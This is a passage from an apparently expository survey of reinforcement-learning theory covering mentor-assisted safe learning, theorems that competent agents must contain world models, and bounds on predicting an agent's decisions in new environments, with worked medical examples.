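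### Earning reward as well as surviving

In this model the agent only has to survive, and its actions need not affect which inputs it sees later. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single run without resets, in an MDP with irreversible actions, while both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than T.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show that an agent can learn despite irreversible mistakes by asking a mentor for help, if regret is defined as how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor. They compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so regret includes the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. If the mentor reaches a state that earns 1 per step and the agent reaches one that earns 0, the agent's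 regret grows with every further step. For states described by n numbers, regret and queries over T steps both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, or T^(3/4) when n = 1.

The proof takes an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense and applies it to the MDP unchanged. Because the algorithm does not observe payoffs, its behavior does not depend on them, so its guarantee holds for every admissible payoff function at once. For any set of states, one such function gives the probability that the next state is in that set. The agent's probability of being in any set of states therefore stays close to the mentor's, and so does its reward. For n = 1, the gap is about T^(−1/4) at each step, which adds up to about T^(3/4) over T steps.

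Over 10⁸ steps, that is an average shortfall of about 1%. It could come from small losses spread over the whole run or from a 1% chance of entering a trap at the start. Either way, it shrinks as T grows.

The conditions on the policy class and the states are like those of the earlier theorem. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state, so advice for one state must lead to nearly the same results in a similar state. The agent must observe the state fully and measure similarity perfectly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare perfect similarity measurement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

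### Starting from a policy known to be safe

An agent may not need a mentor if its designers can give it a safe policy to start from. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies environments with a safety cost as well as a reward. A policy is safe if its expected cost per episode is at most a budget τ. The agent knows one policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below τ. It observes the costs and returns to the start after each episode.

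The algorithm uses the known policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then estimates costs pessimistically and rewards optimistically, and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. With high probability, every policy it uses stays within the budget, and its regret over K episodes is of order √K/(τ − c⁰), where τ is the budget and c⁰ is the known policy's cost. Halving the gap between them doubles this bound.

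An agent with "zero violation" in this sense can still cause accidents. If a death has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, the agent may cause about 100 deaths in 10,000 episodes without violating the constraint. The budget can't be set to zero, because the framework requires a policy with a cost strictly below the budget, and costs are never negative. The theorem therefore suits harms that people accept at a low rate, such as minor damage to equipment, better than harms that must never happen.

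*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) instead assumes that the agent can always do nothing, for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can be arbitrarily harmful. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually as situations become less similar. If situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm has sublinear regret. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, because the agent cannot safely find out where acting is beneficial. The model also requires inaction to be harmless, which is false for an untreated patient in septic shock or a car that stops on a motorway.

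### Using a mentor to rule out dangerous hypotheses

Other algorithms with a mentor use a list of possible environments instead of similarity. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gives each possible environment a probability. It selects the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance among them. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy is worthless in the worst case. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero.

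The probability that the agent never causes a given type of event for the first time approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The proof uses the idea behind the two-model argument, but here it helps the agent. For each such event, the list includes an environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, no observation can distinguish this environment from the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids the event. Designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it. But the guarantee assumes that the true environment is on the list, and the calculations are intractable in general.

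In *delegative reinforcement learning*, Kosoy's agent considers a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must always have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts alone only when all its remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The advisor needs to act well only occasionally, so the agent can end up performing far better than the advisor. If the agent plans over about H steps, its total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). The regret bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so it is useful only for short lists or very long horizons.

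Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a related agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor act. They used a 10-by-10 grid in which a fifth of the squares were permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help in about 7% of steps.

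### Whether the mentor knows what to do

In that grid, the mentor knew every trap, but the theorems that measure regret against a mentor hold even for an incompetent one, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, low regret means very little. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

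That standard is hard to check. By the rule of three, showing that a mentor has a 99% chance of getting through 10⁸ rounds without a catastrophe would require observing about 30 billion decisions without one.

A mentor's average error rate can also understate the risk, because the agent asks for help mainly with unfamiliar inputs, which may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. Suppose the mentor is a doctor who makes a fatal error in one case in 10,000, and all the errors occur among the 1% of cases that are unusual. The doctor's error rate on those cases, which are the ones the agent passes on, is one in 100. If the agent asks about 500 of them, about five patients die, but the agent's regret is zero because the doctor would have made the same errors without the agent.

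Asking mentors what they would do is safer than asking them to approve the agent's own plan. Cohen and Hutter, and Cohen and colleagues, warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one that the mentor would never carry out because it is too complicated or unfamiliar. All the algorithms with a mentor described here take the safer approach. In Kosoy's algorithm, however, even a rare fatal action by the advisor would break the guarantee, because the agent treats whatever the advisor might do as safe.

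Mentors can also know things that the agent cannot observe. In the invented disease described earlier, doctors use hypertension to decide who gets a drug that saves some patients and kills the rest. If the agent's input omits hypertension, two patients can look identical to it and need opposite treatments. Local generalization then fails however similar two inputs are, and copying a competent doctor's answer can kill the next patient. Disagreement among doctors causes a similar difficulty, because the theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, and a hospital's staff may follow several.

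Finally, a mentor may have no more evidence than the agent. In the lever example, a mentor who has seen only a thousand pulls of the left lever cannot tell world H from world F either.

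## How much of its environment a competent agent must have learned

An agent that performs well may have learned a great deal about its environment or almost nothing. In the example of the three switches, an agent with one task in one unchanging environment earned the maximum reward without any information about which switch mattered. But since 2024, several theorems have shown that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of conditions or goals must have learned a *world model*, a representation that predicts the results of actions. The model may be explicit or implicit in the agent's policy.

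The theorems bear on an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not, because the world is its own best model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970 with their "good regulator theorem". But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

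### Good decisions after many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that faces a single decision and must still decide well after interventions change the environment. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every change in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward.

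The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose an agent must say, without examining the patient, whether a patient has an infection, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An evaluator tells it what has happened to the patient.

1. The patient has received an antibiotic. In this environment 80% of such patients are free of infection, so the agent answers "no infection".
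2. The evaluator now describes a mixture. With probability q, the patient has only received the antibiotic. Otherwise, someone has also infected the patient on purpose. If q is 0, the agent answers "infection".
3. "No infection" is correct with probability 0.8q, so the agent's answer flips where 0.8q = 1/2, at q = 0.625.
4. The evaluator did not know the 80% but can now calculate it as 1/(2 × 0.625).

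If the agent's answer flips at q = 0.833 when patients don't get the antibiotic, then 60% of untreated patients are free of infection. The two percentages differ, so the evaluator has also learned that the antibiotic affects infection. The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward, then works back through their causes.

An evaluator can recover only an approximate model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, its answer to the first series of questions can flip anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimates range from 76% to 84%. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the evaluator may miss causal influences weaker than the error. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after any such change.

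Together with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, this implies that no training method that uses only passive records can guarantee low regret after every one of these changes, because such records do not determine the effects of some interventions.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of changes to every variable that matters, including variables it cannot observe. The evaluator must know exactly how the reward depends on those variables, and the best decision must depend on their probabilities. The decision must not influence the variables, so the theorem covers an agent that diagnoses patients but not one that treats them, though Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended. The theorem also has exceptions, such as environments where a variable changes only the spread of the rewards and not their average, but these have probability zero in the same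 sense as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

### Goals that take many steps

Richens and colleagues consider agents that act repeatedly and pursue many goals in one environment. The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward. It has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always observes the current state and can reach every state from every other.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. An evaluator can combine these into sequences and let the agent choose between them. For example, a maintenance robot could be asked either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is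 at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an agent with a deterministic policy, the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

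The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate.

1. The evaluator gives the agent an either-or goal. Both options require it to try action a in state s a total of N times, returning to s after each attempt. To take the first option, the agent must begin with action a and then reach s′ in at most k of the attempts. To take the second, it must begin with a different action b and then reach s′ in more than k of them.
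2. The agent can always get back to s eventually, so its route does not matter. Its best chance of achieving either option is simply the chance of getting that many successes in N independent attempts.
3. The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. The second option is usually easier when k is small, and the first is easier when k is large.
4. The agent's choice switches when k is close to the median number of successes, which is about NP. The evaluator divides the switching value by N to estimate P.

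A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. If P = 0.5, the chance of at most 25 successes is 55.6%, and so is the chance of more than 24. Choosing the less likely option in either case would lower the agent's chance of meeting the goal to 44.4%, a failure rate of 20% relative to the better option. An agent with δ = 0.1 must therefore switch at exactly k = 25, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5. The general bound allows an error of about 0.075; it is looser because it covers every case.

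Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but for P = 0.5 the bound on the error falls from 0.22 at depth 101 to 0.022 at depth 10,001. When the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster than the bound, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

### Rare events and immediate goals

For an event with probability P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the extracted model may leave the event out.

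Even a perfect agent's answers would not show the evaluator that the event is possible. There is a 60.5% chance that the event never happens in 50 attempts, so the agent prefers "at most k" for every k, including zero, just as it would if the event were impossible. A perfect agent's answers first differ between these two cases at 69 attempts, or at about 693,000 for an event with a probability of one in a million. This number grows in proportion to 1/P, like the number of clean trials in the rule of three.

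Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect *myopic* agent, which pursues only goals for the next step, gives no bound on any transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for next-step goals, whatever those effects were. An evaluator who sees only the policy cannot rule out such an environment, so each transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1. At most, the agent's choices show which action is better. A doctor who always picks the drug more likely to keep a patient alive for the next hour may be choosing between survival chances of 95% and 94%, or between 5% and 4%.

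The extracted model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts the results of the agent's actions, but it generally does not show how variables within a state affect one another. For example, if blood pressure and heart rate change in the same step, the transition probabilities may be the same whether blood pressure affects heart rate or heart rate affects blood pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than achieving many goals in one environment.

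### Extracting a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of several experience levels, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
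|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience helped throughout, but increasing the depth beyond 100 made almost no difference. At that point, most of the error came from what the agents had failed to learn.

All the agents had a failure rate of 100% on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience. The average error in the models also fell at about the theorem's rate, 1/√n, as agents became able to pursue deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%.

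This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the procedure on imperfect agents, but every agent in the experiment planned with an explicit world model built from its experience. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it does not test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one anyway.

### Randomized agents, hidden states and average performance

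An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options succeeds half the time whatever P is, because the options' chances add up to one. Its failure rate is never above one half, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that any failure rate below one half is enough to extract a model from a randomized agent. With N attempts, the error is at most

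√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error is 0.12 when P = 0.5 and 0.049 when P = 0.01. For a deterministic agent, the corresponding errors are 0.075 and 0.015. The error still shrinks as 1/√N.

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe the state, even if all states look identical to it. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent can act optimally by moving at random until it has taken action a in state s often enough. Only the first action requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

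A third result requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals. In the original procedure, an either-or goal with 50 attempts combines about 10¹⁵ sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as either r successes in a row or m failures in a row. The agent's choice shows whether P^r is larger than (1 − P)^m. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error then shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

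These goals are simpler to state, but competence at them can be impossible to observe. If P = 0.5, the chance of 50 successes in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. The agent must still choose correctly between two outcomes this unlikely, and nobody could tell from its record of successes whether it did.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low *average* failure rate over a set of test goals and also allows randomized policies. The average error of the extracted model is then at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√N (where N is the number of attempts), a term proportional to the average failure rate, and a smaller correction. With 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 1%, the bound is about 0.03. Deeper goals do not reduce the failure-rate term.

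A low average error can also hide a dangerous mistake. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so the average error can be 0.01 even if 20 of them are completely wrong. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

### What an evaluator gains

An evaluator could use the procedure on an agent whose internal workings are secret or too complicated to understand. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check whether plans are safe in environments that people cannot model on their own. But the evaluator must already know that the agent is competent at all the goals in the queries.

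Testing for that competence may make the procedure unnecessary. In the example with P = 0.5, an agent succeeds 55.6% of the time if it chooses correctly at the switching point and 44.4% of the time if it chooses wrongly. By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator needs about 480 runs to tell these apart with a 5% risk of error. Each run contains 50 attempts, so the evaluator would see action a about 24,000 times and could estimate P with a standard error of 0.003 by counting how often a led to s′. Queries save work only if the evidence of competence comes from somewhere else, such as the agent's record on similar tasks, and the evaluator then has to trust that the record applies to this task.

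The procedure produces a model even if the agent is not competent. For example, if an agent always takes the first option, the procedure estimates zero for every transition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent is incompetent at a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that the extracted model is correct.

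They also prove that competence cannot extend uniformly to goals of every depth. If an imperfect agent's choices are deterministic and depend only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent fail more often than that.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. They tested this in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects it needed were at uncertified ones. Certification requires the true probability of each transition, or a reliable estimate from a simulator or logged data, so it can show where an agent's model is accurate only in parts of the environment that the evaluator already understands.

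An evaluator could instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, whether or not these are true. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure then recovers those beliefs. The evaluator could compare them with what is known about the environment and look for mistakes. This replaces the assumption that the agent is competent with the assumption that it acts consistently on its beliefs, which also needs evidence.

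The theorems on goals also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, which excludes irreversible catastrophes. The extraction procedure depends on this assumption because the agent must return to s after every attempt, which may be impossible if action a can destroy it. The theorems therefore do not cover World F in the lever example, and an evaluator cannot use them to find out whether an agent knows that a lever is fatal.

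### Evidence about current AI systems

These theorems do not depend on how a system works or how its developers trained it, which is one reason to apply them to current AI systems. They also require competence at far fewer goals than their simplest statements suggest, because the original proof uses only about as many either-or goals for each transition as there are attempts. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could lead a system to learn a world model, which would help explain why some systems can do tasks they were not trained on.

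Research on the internal workings of AI systems gives some independent support. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match. However, the representation describes the board's current state, whereas the theorems concern predictions of the effects of actions.

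The main objection is that current systems may not meet the condition of competence. Lu and colleagues note that the performance of agents based on language models varies greatly with the complexity of the environment. A failure rate that covers all goals must be as high as the rate on the worst one, and Richens and colleagues' own agents failed completely on some goals. Success at long tasks does not establish competence either, because many of them let an agent notice mistakes and change course, whereas the queries in the proofs depend on one irrevocable choice between options whose chances of success may be nearly equal.

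A second objection concerns what it means to contain a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the agent's policy, and say explicitly that this does not show the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model in this sense.

The theorems are therefore strong evidence that an agent needs information about its environment to be competent at a wide range of long tasks, but weak evidence that any particular system has an accurate model, because the required level of competence is hard to establish. They may be more useful for challenging claims of competence. If an agent's training data could not have revealed how its environment responds to actions, an evaluator has reason to doubt that the agent is broadly competent there. For example, a developer who claims broad competence for an agent trained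 only on confounded hospital records would have to explain where the missing information came from.

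## Predicting an agent's choices in an environment where it has not been observed

An evaluator can extract a world model only if the agent will respond to a long series of specially designed goals, but often an observer has only a record of what the agent did in one environment and what happened next. Bellot and colleagues asked how well such a record predicts the agent's choices in a different environment. They assume that the agent understands its training environment perfectly, and they derive limits on prediction that apply however long the record is.

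### An agent that knows what its decisions do

The agent sees a context c, which is all the inputs available to it, and makes a decision d. It tries to maximise the expected value of its *utility*, an outcome Y between 0 and 1. Bellot and colleagues represent the agent by an *internal model*, a structural causal model under which the agent's choices are always the best available. This model fits the agent's behaviour, but they do not claim that anything like it exists inside the system. The agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities the model implies.

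Bellot and colleagues' central assumption is *grounding*. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d, its internal model and the environment give the same probabilities to all the variables after do(d). A grounded doctor knows exactly how often each treatment works and what usually accompanies success. The doctor may still be wrong about why a treatment works, and therefore about what would happen if something else changed. They consider grounding a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned by reinforcement in that environment.

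In the training environment, an observer can calculate a grounded agent's choice from the record, because the agent's expectations match the record. In a changed environment, the choice depends on the *preference gap*, which is the expected utility of a decision d minus that of an alternative d*, both calculated with the agent's internal model. The observer doesn't know this model, but can calculate the smallest gap among all models that fit the record. If that gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

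An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, these are the same. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

### Two models that fit the same patients

The medical system described earlier chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is high and 0 if it is low, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. A hidden factor U takes each value from 1 to 5 equally often, and blood pressure is high when U is 1 or 4. The table completes two possible internal models, A and B, by listing the values of U for which the patient does well.

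| Treatment and blood pressure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0, Z = 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Treatment 0, Z = 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Treatment 1, Z = 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Treatment 1, Z = 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |

When nobody interferes with blood pressure, patients with U = 1 or U = 4 have Z = 1, and the other three kinds have Z = 0. In both models, treatment 0 then works when U is 3 or 4, and treatment 1 works when U is 1, 2 or 4. The success rates are 40% and 60%, so the agent gives treatment 1. The two models also give the same frequency for each combination of blood pressure and outcome, so no record from this environment can distinguish them.

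Now suppose the agent must treat patients who take a second drug that holds Z at 1. All five kinds of patient then have high blood pressure, so only the rows with Z = 1 apply. In model A, treatment 0 works for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%. In model B, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An agent with model A would give treatment 1, and an agent with model B would give treatment 0.

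Manski's argument about missing outcomes shows how far the models can disagree. In the record, 40% of patients already had high blood pressure, and the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if they had high blood pressure, so either one could work for all of them or for none.

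| Treatment | Success rate in training | Lowest rate with Z held at 1 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The smallest preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which model B attains. The smallest gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The record does exclude a few models, since without it both gaps could be as low as −1.

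### When the record rules out a decision

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues covers any change that fixes some variables Z at known values z. The observer can rule out d* in context c if and only if some other decision d satisfies

m_d s_d / (s_d + r_d) > (m_d* s_d* + r_d*) / (s_d* + r_d*)

All the terms come from the training environment:

- s_d is the share of cases under decision d in which the context was c and Z already had the value z.
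- m_d is the average utility in those cases.
- r_d is the share of cases under decision d in which Z had some other value, so that the record does not show what would happen at z.

The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d*. Changing Z may also change the context, so any of the cases with another value of Z could end up in context c. Both sides are calculated as if all of them do, with utility 0 on the left and utility 1 on the right. The proof constructs an internal model that fits the record and reaches both extremes at once, so the observer cannot narrow the range without another assumption.

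If the decision affects neither Z nor the context, s and r are the same for both decisions. The condition is then that the difference in average utility between d and d*, multiplied by s, must exceed r. In the medical example, where the agent sees no other inputs, the difference at high blood pressure is 0.5. Multiplying it by s, which is 0.4, gives 0.2, far below the r of 0.6.

Prediction is easier for common values of Z because the record then lacks data on fewer cases. With the same success rates at high blood pressure, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure. If 90% had it, the smallest gap would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. But if Z = z in at most half of the training cases, no results could be decisive, even if one treatment always worked at z and the other never did. An observer with no other knowledge therefore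 cannot predict how an agent will respond to a condition that was rare in training, though people often worry about such conditions.

An agent's choices are also difficult to predict in rare contexts. Suppose the agent sees the patient's heart rate, which blood pressure may influence, and only 10% of training patients had both a given heart rate and high blood pressure. If the success rates in that group are again 100% and 50%, the observer can rule out treatment 0 there only if fewer than 5% of all training patients had low blood pressure.

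The theorem also implies that an observer can never show in advance that a grounded agent will make a particular mistake. The observer can rule out a decision only if it is worse than an alternative in every model that fits the record. The real environment is one of those models, so any decision the observer rules out would be a mistake.

### More environments, vaguer changes

An observer can predict more if the agent is grounded in several environments. Suppose a new drug will fix both blood pressure and heart rate, and only 40% of patients in the ordinary hospital already have both required values. The agent has also trained in a hospital where every patient's blood pressure was fixed at the required value and 80% of patients had the required heart rate. If the success rates among those 80% are again 100% and 50%, the smallest possible gap rises from −0.4 to 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the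 observer can rule out treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an additional environment of this kind never makes the bound worse. The observer can also take the lowest value for one decision from one environment and the highest value for the alternative from another. Their proof that the resulting bound is the best possible works through the case of two environments that together fix every variable the change affects.

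At the other extreme, the agent may learn only that the process behind Z has changed, without learning how. The observer then cannot rule out any preference gap from −1 to 1, whatever the record contains. For example, the agent might believe that everyone with high blood pressure will now have low blood pressure, and vice versa. No record shows how any patient would have done at the opposite blood pressure. The record is therefore consistent with an internal model in which treatment 1 fails for every patient after the switch and treatment 0 always succeeds, and also with a model in which the opposite happens.

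Data about the new population restore some of the lost information. Bellot and colleagues imagine that the hospital starts treating older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure. The agent knows this figure but not what caused the change, and it can see each patient's blood pressure. For patients with high blood pressure, their formula gives lower bounds of about −0.55 and −1 on the two gaps.

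Counting patients shows where these numbers come from. Of every 100 patients in the new population, 90 have high blood pressure. At most 60 of them can be people whose blood pressure would have been low under the old process, so at least 30 resemble the patients on record. In the model least favourable to treatment 1, it fails for all 60 and treatment 0 works for all 60. Treatment 1 still works for the other 30, and treatment 0 works for at most 20 of them. The gap is (30 − 80)/90, or about −0.56, which agrees with the formula apart from rounding. The same count for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives (10 − 90)/90, or about −0.89, so the formula's −1 is too pessimistic. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is not always the best possible, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula does not show it.

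### What the agent believes about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether the agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define fairness and harm using counterfactuals in the agent's internal model.

For fairness, they take Z to be a protected attribute such as race or gender, with values z0 and z1. The *counterfactual fairness gap* for people in group z0 is the utility the agent believes they would have had if they had belonged to group z1, minus the utility it expects them to have as they are. An agent "intends" to be fair in this sense if the gap is zero for every decision and context. For any grounded agent,

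−E_d[Y | z0, c] ≤ fairness gap ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z0, c]

The record gives the actual success rate of patients in group z0, but not the rate the same patients would have had as members of the other group, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If their actual rate is 70%, the gap can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has width 1 and includes zero, so behaviour cannot show that an agent intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

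Bellot and colleagues also consider *direct discrimination*, the effect of changing the attribute while holding everything else fixed. They point out that behaviour constrains the agent's beliefs about this effect, which could otherwise lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but the constraint is weak. The width of their range is 2 minus the probability of the context, so it is never below 1. The range always includes zero, so an observer cannot detect intended discrimination of this kind from behaviour alone.

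Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. A decision d harms someone, compared with a baseline decision d0, if the person does badly under d but would have done well under d0. If E_d is the average utility of d in training, and utility is either 0 or 1, the share of people whom the agent believes d would harm satisfies

max{0, E_d0 − E_d} ≤ harm ≤ min{E_d0, 1 − E_d}

The paper prints different limits, max{0, E_d + E_d0 − 1} and min{E_d, E_d0}, but these apply to the share of people who would do well under both decisions. In the medical example, the corrected limits imply that the agent believes treatment 0 would harm between 20% and 60% of patients compared with treatment 1. The printed limits, 0% and 40%, would wrongly allow the agent to believe that treatment 0 harms nobody.

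The range for harm is never wider than 0.5. It is narrower than the range for fairness because the record contains the success rates of both decisions, and the only unknown is how the successes overlap. These beliefs concern the training environment, where grounding fixes both success rates.

### Imperfect beliefs and proxy goals

Real agents are unlikely to be perfectly grounded, so Bellot and colleagues repeat the medical example with weaker assumptions. Under *approximate grounding*, the agent's probabilities can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so no event's probability can be wrong by more than 0.1. Under a *proxy objective*, the agent maximises its own notion of health, Y*, instead of the recorded Y. They assume only that when Y = 1, Y* is also 1 at least 90% of the time.

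| Assumption about the agent | Smallest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Smallest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy objective, 90% agreement when Y = 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy objective, no known agreement | −1 | −1 |

The values for approximate grounding come from sampling random probabilities close to the true ones and keeping the lowest gap. Random samples rarely reach the extremes, and the exact minima are −0.6 and −0.9. Small errors in an agent's beliefs make its choices harder to predict, but not always impossible. If 90% of training patients had high blood pressure, the smallest gap for treatment 1 would fall from 0.35 to 0.15, but the observer could still rule out treatment 0.

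The proxy objective is a more serious problem. The lower bound is 0.9 × P_d(Y = 1, z) − 1, which is never above zero, so this assumption alone never lets the observer rule out a decision. The assumption limits how often the agent counts a success as a failure but not how often it counts a failure as a success, so the agent might consider every patient who receives treatment 0 a success. If the observer also knew that the agent counts at most 10% of failures as successes, the smallest gap for treatment 1 would be about 0.2 when 90% of patients have high blood pressure. Such limits require evidence about the agent's goals, which is difficult to obtain from tests.

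An agent may also fail to choose the best option when another is almost as good. If it reliably avoids a decision only when an alternative is better by more than λ, the observer needs the smallest gap to be greater than λ, not just greater than zero. A gap of 0.35 is enough for an agent with λ = 0.2 but not for one with λ = 0.4.

### What a known causal structure adds

Knowledge of causal structure can make an unpredictable agent predictable. In the original medical example, suppose the observer knows that, in the agent's internal model, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome. The agent then expects the success rates recorded at high blood pressure, 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, to apply to everyone who takes the second drug. The preference gap is exactly 0.5, so the observer can predict that the agent will give treatment 1. Models A and B violate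 this assumption because U influences both blood pressure and the outcome.

Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption also helps, namely that no hidden factor connects Z and Y among patients with the same value of some recorded variable W. Suppose W has two values that are equally common among patients with high blood pressure. In that group, treatment 1 always works, while treatment 0 works for 75% of patients with one value of W and 25% of those with the other. The second drug may change W in patients who had low blood pressure, so the observer doesn't know how common each value will be. But each must occur in at least 20% of patients, so the expected success rate of treatment 0 lies between 35% and 65%, instead of between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1 is certain to work, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

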